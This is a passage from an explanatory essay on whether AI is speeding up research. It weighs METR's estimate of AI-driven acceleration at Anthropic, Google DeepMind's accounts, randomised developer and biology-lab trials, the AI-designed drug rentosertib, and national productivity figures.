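The nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff had access to internal data at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks and used about fifteen interviews and data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

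Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would make AI's contribution roughly a 1.7-fold speed-up.

The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which suit AI best. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

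Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four capability measures sped up, apparently because companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes models of both kinds, so some of the later speed-up could come from this change in method rather than from AI doing research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

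METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can infer little about future acceleration from a doubling. If thinking and experiments matter equally and compute is fixed, a doubled rate of progress is already the maximum when σ is 0.5, but far below the maximum when σ is close to 1. In practice, compute has also been growing.

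Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

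A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both accounts could be true, since AI could be doing a lot of the work while harder problems keep the index from rising faster than before, as with Moore's Law. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's role to promote the company.

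Code output is a particularly bad guide to research productivity. Thomas Kwa, in an analysis that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with, considers researchers who spend half of their time coding. If code and other work were perfect complements, even instant coding could at most double the useful code they produce, because they would only have time to do twice as much of the other work. So if a company's code output rises much more than twofold, either researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for example by trying more ideas with less thought about each, or much of the extra code has little value.

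### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems because they compare the same kind of work with and without AI. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected to be 24 percent faster and afterwards still believed they had been 20 percent faster. This misjudgement is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's survey, although OpenAI's researchers have much better tools than those developers had in early 2025.

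METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers needed 4 percent less. AI seemed to have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, but neither result was statistically significant.

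The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out understates its benefit. METR decided to change the design for this reason. Controlled trials may become harder to run as AI becomes more important and the need for them grows.

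Neither trial measures research progress. Finishing one task faster doesn't show what a team does with the time saved, and a person with one assistant works differently from a researcher running several agents at once. Both trials also predate the current models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even with ordinary tests.

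### Drugs and laboratory work

Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug from generative AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Xu and colleagues reported a trial of 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and short, so larger and longer trials may not reproduce its results.

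In September 2026, Insilico began a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators usually require before approving a drug. Its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

The drug's timeline shows how little time a faster start can save. In February 2021 the company announced that it had gone from choosing a target to choosing a molecule in under 18 months. The drug then took about five and a half years to reach the Phase 3 trial. If approval takes another three and a half years, the whole process will have taken ten and a half, and the stage that AI sped up will be only about a seventh of that. Even if AI had finished that stage immediately, the rest would still take nine years.

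This is one drug, and Insilico has a strong incentive to publicise its successes. The project also started in 2019 with far weaker AI, so it can't show what current systems would do. Those systems might help more by picking drugs that fail less often, but a single drug that hasn't finished its trials is no evidence for or against that.

At least one good randomised trial has tested whether AI models help with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with AI finished a core set of tasks, compared with 7 percent of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

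So few people finished that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did somewhat better at four of the five tasks. For instance, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

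The result fits the idea that manual skill limits how much advice can help, since a novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate a dish. But the participants were not researchers, and the trial tested whether they could carry out known procedures. An experienced biologist already has the manual skill and might get much more out of AI, especially in deciding which experiment to run.

### Bottlenecks, automation, or both

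So far, the fields fall in the order Jones predicted. AI has produced results in mathematics that would have astonished people two years ago. AI research may be anywhere from no faster to about three times as fast, depending on the company and the method. Drug development has a promising candidate, but the wait is still as long as usual.

Widening automation explains the change in mathematics much better than cheaper computation does. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sixteen months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Arithmetic didn't become much cheaper in that time, but AI took over work that mathematicians had done themselves, including most of the search for a proof, and Lean took over much of the checking. Economists who think σ is low would expect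 this wider automation to matter, and their critics said it was missing from the history of computing.

The remaining limits are consistent with complementary bottlenecks. OpenAI's researchers still do the planning and compete for chips, and Insilico still has to wait for patients. But the same pattern could arise without strong complementarity. Suppose that σ is 1 and AI makes thinking a thousand times more productive. A field where thinking has a weight of 90 percent would speed up 500-fold, while one where it has a weight of 20 percent would speed up only fourfold. Different weights are therefore enough to explain why some fields benefit more than others. To detect a low σ, we would have to see a field such as drug development stop benefiting as AI keeps improving, but drug development has hardly begun to benefit.

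Mathematics may also be ahead because computers can check proofs automatically, which lets companies train AI on huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. Answers in biology can't be checked so easily. AI may therefore have automated more of mathematics because the subject was easier to learn, rather than because it needs no experiments. One way to test this would be to look at fields that consist almost entirely of thinking but have no automatic checker, such as philosophy or much of history. If AI made little difference there, the need for experiments would not be the main thing holding it back elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this, and it would be hard to say what counts as progress in philosophy.

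### National productivity figures

None of this shows up clearly in national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) reports that American output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

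That is weak evidence against a research acceleration, because better research raises productivity only after firms turn it into products and other firms adopt them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to national income. If regulators approve rentosertib around 2030, patients will benefit, but hardly any of that benefit will appear in output per hour. Building data centres, by contrast, raises measured output even if the AI they run never improves research.

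Even a very large long-run effect would be hard to detect at first. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years, which he compares to three Industrial Revolutions. Yet the difference in growth is only 0.8 percentage points a year. If growth in a typical year differs from its average by 1.5 points, it would take about 14 years of data to distinguish the higher rate from chance variation.
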